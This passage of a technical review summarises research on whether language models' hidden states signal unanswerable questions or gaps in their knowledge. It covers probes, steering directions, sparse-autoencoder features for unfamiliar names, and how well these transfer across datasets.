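| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Reset | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Original | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Reset | 78.1% | 13.0% |

The real data show the same pattern as the two-dimensional example. In the first row, recall is nearly perfect, but a gate using that threshold would block five out of six questions that the passage answers. In the third row, the gate would rarely block an answerable question but would miss most of the unanswerable ones. Resetting the threshold makes the same directions useful again.

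A fairer measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for unanswerable questions and the F1 for answerable ones. Averaging the published macro-F1 scores over both models gives:

| | Same dataset | Other datasets, original threshold | Other datasets, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 87.1 | 67.3 | Not tested |
| Direction | 83.1 | 70.8 | 80.5 |

With the original thresholds, the direction's advantage over the classifier on new datasets was less than four points. The direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 dataset combinations for each model. MuSiQue was the only test set on which classifiers from other datasets did better than directions, by about 8 points in one model and about 12 in the other.

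Resetting the threshold brings the direction within three points of its performance on its own dataset. But Lavi and colleagues didn't reset the classifier's threshold, so it's unclear how much of the classifier's drop also came from a badly placed threshold. Resetting a threshold also takes labelled questions from the new dataset, and the experiment used 800. Someone who puts a gate in front of a company's document search, for example, would first have to collect questions that its documents don't answer.

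(One of the reset results is uncertain. For the NQ direction on MuSiQue in Llama, the main results give a macro-F1 of 77.1, but the appendix of Lavi and colleagues' preprint gives figures that imply about 58. Using the appendix figures would lower the average in the table by about a point.)

The directions also transferred to some questions without passages. With a reset threshold, they reached an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, although wording alone separates answerable from unanswerable questions well in that dataset. On CREPE, a set of online forum questions with false premises, they reached only 59 to 62.

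### Mistakes in the labels

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that the direction had misclassified, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from NQ. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels in the datasets. One of the mislabelled questions asked where the ileum is in the body. The passage described the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine, but NQ's label was "unanswerable".

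In another 12 cases, the answer was in the passage but not clearly connected to the question. For example, one question asked for the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, while the passage listed the Speaker and other officers who receive special office suites. Six questions had odd grammar or misprints, such as "MAC agent" for "MCA agent", and three made sense only with the article's title, which the model hadn't seen.

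So a score of 80 or 85 on these datasets somewhat understates how well the method detects missing answers, but it's hard to say by how much, because the 26% is a share of the errors, not of all labels. Nobody checked the questions that the direction classified "correctly", and some of those labels must be wrong too.

### What the probe might be detecting

Later experiments by Kamiński and colleagues repeated the basic finding on six current models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or vice versa, had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.90. Shuffling the training labels lowered AUROC to between 0.47 and 0.52, so the high dimensionality of the hidden states doesn't by itself explain the probes' success.

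AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results can test whether only the threshold fails on new data. They are lower than the 0.94 to 0.98 that the same models averaged within a single dataset. The ranking of questions therefore also gets worse on a new dataset, though it remains well above chance.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, made the task harder by adding a third class. They gave 16 models questions, each with five documents that contained the answer, lacked it or contained two conflicting answers. Each of the 2,391 questions appeared once in each form, and the researchers replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't rely on memory. A linear classifier that read one layer at the last token of the prompt sorted up to 91% of the cases correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. It reached 69% even on a model with 90 million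 parameters. The middle layers were usually the most informative, as Lavi and colleagues had also found.

A classifier that used only word frequencies got 36%. This rules out simple wording cues, but the hidden state might still reflect something other than answerability. A language model can compare the question with the documents, which a linear classifier on word counts can't do. Its hidden state might therefore show how closely the best document matches the subject of the question, which often goes with containing the answer. SQuAD 2.0 is a stricter test of this because its unanswerable questions were written to fit the passage.

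Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, provide some evidence on this. They trained one set of probes on SQuAD 2.0 in the usual way and another after deleting the passage from every unanswerable example. The second set could have learned simply to detect an empty space where the passage should be. They then tested both on questions with their passages in place, reading the hidden state at the last token of the prompt:

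| Model | AUROC, trained with passages | AUROC, trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.934 | 0.904 |

The probes trained without any unanswerable questions that came with a passage still ranked such questions well, which suggests that the hidden state represents a missing passage and an unhelpful one in partly similar ways. But the usual training gave better rankings in both models, and changing the threshold cannot make up the difference. Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading too much into results on RepLiQA, where their probes reached 0.98 to 0.996, because simple features of the text help predict its labels.

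A high AUROC doesn't guarantee better replies. Zhang and colleagues used their probes as a gate to block answers to questions that seemed unanswerable. Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.947 on similar questions, but they couldn't establish that the gate improved on the model's unchanged replies. The prompt already told the model to abstain when the passage had no answer, so the gate could help only when the model answered anyway, and it also blocked some correct answers.

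All of these experiments used questions about supplied text, so their success doesn't by itself imply that the signal can be read when a question is unanswerable for other reasons. Du and Hu also report a readable signal for formally impossible questions such as cot(−540°).

### Steering along the direction

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lavi and colleagues added it to the hidden state at several strengths and counted abstentions. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted the direction at the same strength, abstention fell to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones.

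The steering results show that the direction can cause or suppress abstention, but they are weaker evidence that it represents answerability. The second step of the method selected whichever direction did most to make the model write "un", and Lavi and colleagues measured the effect of steering on the same questions they used for that selection, so a large effect was to be expected. Also, a model that abstains on nearly every question isn't distinguishing between them, and a direction that meant only "write 'unanswerable' next" would have had the same effect. The link to answerability comes from the classification results, because the method computes those scores without changing the model.

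*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found similarly indiscriminate abstention in a test of social bias. Each question had an "unknown" option, which was correct only when the context didn't give the answer. Steering changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of the questions the context didn't answer, but also on 20.8% of those it did. On questions about religion that the context answered, accuracy fell from 48% to 8%. A measure that counted only stereotyped answers would have shown an improvement.

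The choice of examples also affects how well steering works, because subtracting averages captures every consistent difference between the two sets of questions. Itai and colleagues compared directions from matched pairs, such as the *Casino Royale* questions with and without "2006", to directions from unrelated sets of questions. In Qwen3-4B, the directions from matched pairs affected abstention more, even though each came from only 64 pairs. Random directions had no effect.

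Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether Flan-UL2 uses this signal by removing it. They altered the model's last-layer state at the start of the reply so that a linear probe could no longer recover answerability. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 87.1% to 82.0%. This suggests that the model's replies depended partly on the information the probe used. The model still recognised some unanswerable questions, perhaps from information that a linear probe can't detect or that remained in other layers and tokens, since the edit affected only one of each.

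## Do models register the limits of their own knowledge?

A model can check whether a passage answers a question by comparing the two. But if the prompt only asks for Christoph Schlingensief's occupation, nothing in it shows whether the model ever learned the answer, so a signal that it didn't has to come from the model itself. Several studies have found such signals, but they may not all represent the same thing. Some seem to track how likely the model is to be right, while others track whether a name is familiar or whether the model is about to abstain.

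Researchers usually test what a model knows by asking it questions, such as where the Empire State Building is. *Inside-Out* (2025) objects that the reply may change with the phrasing of the question or the method of choosing tokens, and that one correct reply doesn't show full knowledge, since a model that knows the fact should recognise both "NYC" and "New York City" as correct. The paper proposes checking whether the model scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one. Most work on internal signals uses a simpler check of whether one or more of the model's replies are correct.

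### Predicting success from the question

In an early attempt, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering a question, the probability that the model knew the answer.

For each question in TriviaQA, a large quiz dataset, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output added to the model learned to predict the label at the last token of the question. If this output gives a probability *p*, the training penalty for the 30 copies is

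penalty = −20 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when 20/*p* = 10/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3. The model therefore learns to predict its own success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100. A model that picks a number at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

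The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's predictions after training on TriviaQA alone, and after training on TriviaQA plus arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python problems. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Tested on | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
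| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Transfer from TriviaQA to new tasks improved with model size, but the probabilities were often far off on those tasks. On LAMBADA, they were low for nearly every question, so any fixed threshold would have had to be reset.

Because training changed the whole model along with the new output, the experiment shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that an ordinary model already represents this in a readable form. Kadavath and colleagues also found that, in ordinary use, accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the last option in a multiple-choice exam with "none of the above". The largest model rarely chose the new option even after seeing 20 examples.

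### A direction for right and wrong answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for the signal in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without changing the models. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model replied. They then used the same subtraction as Lavi and colleagues, but between questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly rather than answerable and unanswerable ones. A higher score along the resulting direction predicted a correct answer.

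They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and the best one was usually between the middle and the end of the model. The method needs little data. A direction from 160 questions worked fairly well, and one from 2,560 worked as well as one from the full set of 48,540.

They then applied the TriviaQA direction to other subjects. Three new datasets contained questions about which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal. The fourth contained simple sums, such as 5 plus 2, and the fifth was GSM8K.

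There were two comparisons. In one, the models stated their confidence as a percentage. In the other, a classifier read only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. This classifier could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, but it had no access to the model's hidden state. Averaging the published AUROCs over the six models gives:

| Tested on | Direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
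|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, a classifier using only the question text predicted success slightly better than the hidden-state direction did. The direction did better only on new subjects, where patterns in the wording of quiz questions were less useful, though not in every case. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted success on simple sums better than the direction did (0.91 versus 0.84), and the text classifier did better on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B.

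### Why the direction falters on maths problems

The direction predicts success on simple sums, so numbers alone aren't the obstacle. A typical GSM8K problem takes several steps. For example, if Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, she sold 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. One possible explanation is that success depends on steps the model hasn't yet worked out when the probe reads its state.

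Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest instead that the model represents success at recall and success at reasoning along different directions. In support, a direction trained on GSM8K predicted success on other GSM8K problems reasonably well. The model's state before it answers therefore contains some relevant information, though this might only be the problem's length or complexity.

Results on this test may also have been unusually hard to predict. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, which is low for models of this kind and suggests that they often answered without writing out the steps. A probe that reads the model's internal state while it works through a problem might do better, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recommend this approach for future research.

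### Where the "I don't know" replies lie

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, though the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. On average, these questions scored even lower on the direction than questions the models answered wrongly, so the direction may represent something like confidence.

Individual examples from Mistral 7B fit this reading. Among the birth-year questions it answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. One of its highest-scoring errors was giving 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. One of the lowest scores was for a question about Victoria, a member of the German royal family, to which the model replied that it didn't know.

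This result follows partly from the method. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so those replies helped define its negative end. They also didn't steer the models along the direction, which leaves open whether it affects the decision to abstain.

### How much does the wording explain?

The good performance of the text classifier on TriviaQA raises the possibility that some probes mostly detect difficult-looking questions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this by comparing each probe with the best of four classifiers that saw only the question and labels such as its subject. Using samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Kazei measured how many percentage points of accuracy the hidden state added:

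| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

On PopQA, which contains questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, the hidden state added far more in Llama than in either Qwen model, including the larger one, so size can't explain the gap. The gap also doesn't come mainly from Llama's frequent abstentions, since the probe still added 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA after Kazei removed them.

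Kazei's tentative explanation is a stage in Llama 3's training in which Meta's researchers tested what the model knew and taught it to abstain on questions it answered confidently but wrongly. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no equivalent stage. But the model families differ in many other ways, and nobody has trained the same model with and without this stage.

Llama's probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always choosing the more common label when Kazei applied it to another dataset. The Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that simple rule on average. These results look worse than those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who found that a direction in Qwen 2.5 7B transferred well to cities and birth years. But they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, while Kazei counted right and wrong classifications at the original threshold. Threshold shifts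 like those Lavi and colleagues found on MuSiQue could therefore explain some of the poor transfer.

### Probes compared with first-token entropy

A model's output also contains a cheap sign of uncertainty, which a hidden-state probe ought to beat. Before writing the first token of its answer, the model gives each possible token *v* a probability *p*(*v*). The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are:

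*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, *H* is log 4, or about 1.39. If one token has 95% and another has 5%, *H* is only 0.20. (Semantic entropy, a costlier relative, compares the meanings of several complete answers.)

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two signals on 4,000 PopQA questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one main answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, and five more answers by random sampling. When none of the six was right and the main answer was wrong, Sadeghi and Becker called the error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it and confident if at least four did.

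The probe learned to predict whether at least one of the six answers would be right. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so it used no more of the model's text than the entropy did.

Sadeghi and Becker first took the questions where the main answer was wrong or an abstention, and tested how well each signal identified those where a sampled answer was right. The probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.37 higher than the entropy's. In Llama and Gemma, entropy did about as well as guessing or worse. A likely reason is that entropy can be low when a model abstains. For example, a model may put almost all its probability on "I" as the first word, as in "I don't know", even though it has no answer to give.

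The result reversed when the task was to separate uncertain errors from confident ones. Entropy did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The difference was statistically clear in Llama and Gemma. Combining the two signals didn't clearly improve on entropy alone in any model. Entropy had an advantage on this task because the label depended on how much the sampled answers varied, and entropy measures the spread of the probabilities from which the model samples.

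The training labels also limit what the probe shows. The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, and abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "no right answer" group. The probe may have learned mainly to distinguish questions on which the model would abstain from questions it would get right. Among questions the model answered wrongly, the probe was only slightly better than guessing at finding those where a sample was right, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.64. Five samples are also few for this purpose, since a model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will miss it in all five samples in 77% of cases.

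### Confident errors resist steering

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward "unknown", using the difference between the average states of the two groups. The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points:

| Questions | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

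Each direction in the table had the same measured effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text, so the "unknown" direction did more than disturb the model. But it left nearly all the confident errors unchanged, and neither the user nor repeated sampling is likely to catch those. Stronger steering began to change them only when it also made the models abstain on many questions they had answered correctly.

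Steering the model only on questions that the probe flagged spared some correct answers. In Qwen, this preserved 84% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and reduced the number of lost correct answers from 14 to 4. In Llama, flagging questions by entropy preserved more of the extra abstentions than the probe did (90% compared with 65%) but spared fewer correct answers. The hidden-state probe therefore had no general advantage over entropy, which is computed from the model's output, for choosing which questions to steer on.

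### Sparse features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A direction computed from averages may mix several signals, such as the difficulty of a question and the fame of its subject. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse features to look for a narrower signal of whether a model recognises the person, place or work in a question.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each sparse feature was active on the last token of the name:

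separation score = share of unknown names − share of known names

For a feature that marks known names, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that work for every type of name, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's lowest score across the four types and chose the feature with the highest one. In an invented example, one feature scores 0.85 for players, 0.80 for films, 0.75 for cities and 0.40 for songs, while another scores between 0.65 and 0.70 on all four. They would choose the second, because its lowest score is 0.65 and the first feature's is 0.40. They also excluded features that were often active on random text.

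The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The second was also active on the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown names were active more often and features for known names less often.

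For the steering test, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name feature raised abstention to nearly 100% for every type of name, well above the average for ten random features. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along this feature's direction, abstention fell sharply. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention slightly. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when they added the known-name feature.

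These effects are causal, but the added vectors were about twice as large as the hidden state. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features came from autoencoders trained on the original model, before its developers taught it to act as a chatbot. Since the same features control abstention in the chat version, Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a distinction the model already had. They also found that the features may work by changing how the model retrieves facts about a name. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, normally draw these facts from the name's last token. Adding the unknown-name feature made some of these heads attend less to that token, even for famous names.

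### Recognising a name and recalling a fact

A model can recognize a name and still answer wrongly, so Ferrando and colleagues separately searched chat models for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out abstentions. The best feature in the first-generation Gemma 2B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active in passages about undisclosed or unresolved matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The signal is useful but far weaker than the near-perfect separation the steering results might suggest. Whether features like this transfer across datasets of unanswerable questions is a separate issue.

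A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives an example of recognition without accuracy. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering with the features for recognised names still worked. We would expect this of features that respond to familiarity, but not of features that track whether the recalled fact is correct.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed a circuit that could explain how this gap produces invented answers. They traced which features promote or suppress others in an approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose parts are easier to interpret than the original model's. In their account, the model declines by default because the chat format activates features that promote an "I can't answer" reply. A name also activates features for unfamiliar names, unless recognition of the name suppresses them.

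With Michael Batkin, an unknown person, nothing overrides the default, so the model says it can't identify his sport. With Michael Jordan, recognition suppresses the default and the model answers "Basketball". The failure appears when someone asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates features for known people and known answers, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
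3. These features suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, even though the model hasn't retrieved a paper he wrote.
4. With abstention suppressed, the model produces a plausible title from his field, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy wasn't one of its authors.

When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features enough, the model declined to name a paper. They also asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and the model declined without any intervention. Boosting the known-answer features then made it invent one.

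The account explains why models can invent facts about subjects they partly know while declining questions about completely unfamiliar people. But it rests on a few hand-picked prompts in one model, and the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model abstain on the question about Jordan, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the decision.

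### A small model that answers by default

Kazei reports a different default in Qwen3-1.7B. The 784 new test questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the model's training data ended. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. All 147 abstentions were on questions about the later events, and nearly all questions of that type mentioned a year. The model always attempted an answer to questions about obscure older facts. For example, it confidently gave the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

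A probe was better than the question's text at predicting whether a model would abstain or give a wrong answer, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be noise. Kazei then used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to decompose the probe's direction in Qwen. Several features represented apologies, hedges and formal politeness. One promoted the word "As", which usually began the model's abstentions ("As of my knowledge cutoff…"). This feature was active before every abstention, but also before 49% of the wrong answers.

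Steering with the "As" feature made an abstention opening the most probable first word for all 30 wrong answers that Kazei tested. Only about a third of the full replies were abstentions, because the model often wrote the opening and then answered anyway. Forcing the model to begin with those words had about the same result. Steering in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers, so few of the abstentions had replaced correct answers. It also left at least 93% of correct answers intact.

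Kazei found no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most associated with wrong answers represented topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains as an exception, whereas Anthropic describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as abstaining by default. The difference may come from training after the initial text-prediction stage. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly.

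The two accounts differ less on invented answers than on defaults. In Anthropic's account, the model invents an answer about Karpathy and answers correctly about Jordan because it recognizes the name in each case, so that account doesn't require a special feature for inventing things either.

Kazei's search could have missed an unfamiliar-name feature in Qwen3-1.7B. It used a single autoencoder, which was trained on the version of Qwen without chat training and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. The search covered the last token of the prompt near the end of the model, while Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the middle layers at the last token of a name.

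If Kazei is right about this model, the clearest signal in its hidden state is of little use to a gate, because it predicts abstentions the model will make anyway. To stop invented answers, the gate would have to rely on the much weaker signal of correctness.

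## Is there one signal for all unanswerable questions, or several?

The evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of unanswerable question partly in the same way and partly separately. Probes transfer well between datasets whose questions lack answers for the same reason, but unreliably between other datasets. Yet adding a direction derived from one kind of question to a model's hidden state also makes the model abstain on other kinds, and even on questions it can answer. The amount of overlap matters for building detectors. If all kinds shared one representation, a developer could train a detector on whichever kind is easiest to label, such as maths problems with a number deleted, and use it for the rest. With separate representations, each kind would need its own labelled examples, and a detector could miss any kind that its developer hadn't thought of.

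### Moving probes between datasets

Kamiński and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer. They used two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: maths problems that omit information (SUM and UMWP), questions about passages that omit the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" (SelfAware and KUQ). They took about 600 questions from each dataset, half of them unanswerable. For each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, they trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to the others without adjustment.

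They read all of a model's probes from a single layer, the one with the highest average within-dataset AUROC. They first chose this layer using four datasets, then chose again after adding MuSiQue and KUQ, which changed the layer for three models.

| Training and test data | AUROC in the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, or the reverse | 0.77–0.90 |
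| Maths to SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse, first choice of layer | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths to SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse, second choice of layer | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths to MuSiQue, or the reverse, second choice of layer | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer within a ground was good in every model. Between maths and passages, it ranged from excellent to worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe usually gave the answerable question the higher score, so reversing its scores would give 0.83. The hidden state at that layer still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but in the opposite direction.

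Before the first run, Kamiński and colleagues set a rule for concluding that a model represents the kinds of unanswerable questions separately. The probes' average AUROC on datasets they weren't trained on had to be either at most 0.65 or at least 0.20 below their average within datasets. Four of the six models met the rule, two of them narrowly. When the researchers instead chose each probe's layer using only its training dataset, all six met it.

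They also trained probes on every kind of question but one, then tested them on the kind left out. In Gemma 4 31B, these probes reached 0.94 on passages, 0.81 on questions nobody can answer and 0.78 on maths. In Ministral 3 8B, they reached 0.87, 0.68 and 0.67. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best layer for each left-out kind after seeing the results. Still, a detector trained on several kinds of question would probably do better than guessing on a new kind.

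### What word counts can explain

Probes trained on SelfAware failed to transfer to SUM, even though they had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware. This looks like the best evidence for separate signals, but the failure may be due to the dataset, since word frequencies alone separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions almost as well.

A probe trained on SelfAware could therefore succeed by learning to tell philosophical questions from quiz questions. That distinction would be useless on SUM, where both versions of a problem are competition maths and differ only by a small edit. The probe could fail there even if the model represented both kinds of unanswerability in the same way.

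KUQ has the same flaw, so it isn't an independent check. A word-frequency classifier trained on either dataset scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other.

Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the word cues by predicting each question's hidden state from its word frequencies and subtracting the prediction. New probes trained on the remainder still reached 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the hidden state contains more than word counts. The table shows how well these probes transferred. In its last two columns, KUQ figures average both directions of transfer, and maths figures average SUM and UMWP.

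| Model | SelfAware to SUM, original | SelfAware to SUM, word cues removed | Between SelfAware and KUQ, word cues removed | SelfAware to maths, word cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
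| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Removing the word cues raised transfer to SUM in every model, and three models reached 0.77 or more. If questions that nobody can answer had their own signal, we would also expect better transfer between SelfAware and KUQ than from SelfAware to maths. Only Granite showed a clear difference of this kind. The gap was about 0.02 in three models, and transfer to maths was better in both Gemma models.

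The correction may remove real information about answerability, since the date in "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" helps make the question unanswerable. It may also leave other differences of style, such as sentence structure. Kamiński and colleagues say that settling the matter would require a set of such questions paired with answerable ones that match them in wording.

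### Angles depend on the scale

Comparing the directions themselves may not avoid these problems. Kamiński and colleagues subtracted average states to get a direction for each dataset, then measured the angles between the directions. In all six models, the SelfAware direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the maths and passage directions than those were from each other.

But angles depend on how widely each number in the hidden state varies. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the second varies ten times as widely as the first. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 84 degrees apart. If we divide the second number by ten so that both vary equally, the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

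When Kamiński and colleagues rescaled the states in a similar way, the extra distance was no longer clearly positive in any model and was clearly negative in three. Even without rescaling, replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue reversed the result in both Gemma models.

They conclude that transfer within a ground is robust, but that the separation of questions nobody can answer remains "unresolved". Lavi and colleagues' earlier results are similarly uneven. Their passage directions worked fairly well on SelfAware after the threshold was reset, but poorly on false premises.

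### Searching for a general sparse feature

An autoencoder learns its features without answerability labels, so one of them might capture a general concept where a probe would learn the quirks of its training set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model by searching about 131,000 features for those that best separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions. The best single features classified about 80% of new SQuAD questions correctly, while probes reached about 90%.

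They then applied both to four other kinds of data:

- Short questions about a sentence, such as "Where was the arrest?" when the sentence gives no place. Some features matched the probe here.
- Yes-or-no questions from a dataset called BoolQ, with passages that may not settle them. The SQuAD features did badly.
- Equations such as *n* × *t* when only *n* and *u* have values. Several features and the probe did well at layer 31, but results were considerably worse at layer 20.
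- Questions about the age of someone in a short article, who was either a famous actor or an invented person. A few features did fairly well at layer 31, while the probe did badly.

The last result makes sense if the detector checks whether the passage contains the answer. One article describes Gerard Butler as a great actor, another describes the invented Tania Scott the same way, and neither gives an age, so such a detector should classify both questions as unanswerable. Telling them apart requires a signal that the model has learned about the person, like the features for familiar names that Ferrando and colleagues found.

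Probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so shifts in the probes' scores may explain part of the variation.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with more than 80% accuracy, but often not one they had picked when searching SQuAD. Combining up to five SQuAD features improved results on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature. Features found by searching BoolQ instead transferred considerably worse, perhaps because all of BoolQ's unanswerable examples came from pairing a question with the passage for a similar question.

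A general feature may therefore exist even if there is no good way to find it. Finding the right feature for a new kind of question still took labelled examples of that kind, which a general feature was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Steering one kind of abstention with another's direction

The evidence for a shared signal comes mainly from steering. Itai and colleagues computed three directions, one each from ambiguous questions, questions about invented people and things, and harmful requests. They made the matched pairs for these directions by having a language model, Kimi K3, replace the part of a question that mattered and change as little else as possible. They then steered Qwen3-4B on 128 new pairs of each kind.

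Each direction affected its own kind of abstention, mostly in the middle layers. The model originally answered 1940 to the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" Adding the ambiguity direction made it respond with a question about which bill the user meant. But adding a direction also made the model abstain more on questions it should have answered.

Subtracting a direction also affected other kinds of question. Without the ambiguity direction, the model abstained less on questions about invented things, but its safety refusals hardly changed. Subtracting either of the other two directions affected both other kinds of question. For example, when asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model at first gave an uncertain answer. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress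 who doesn't exist.

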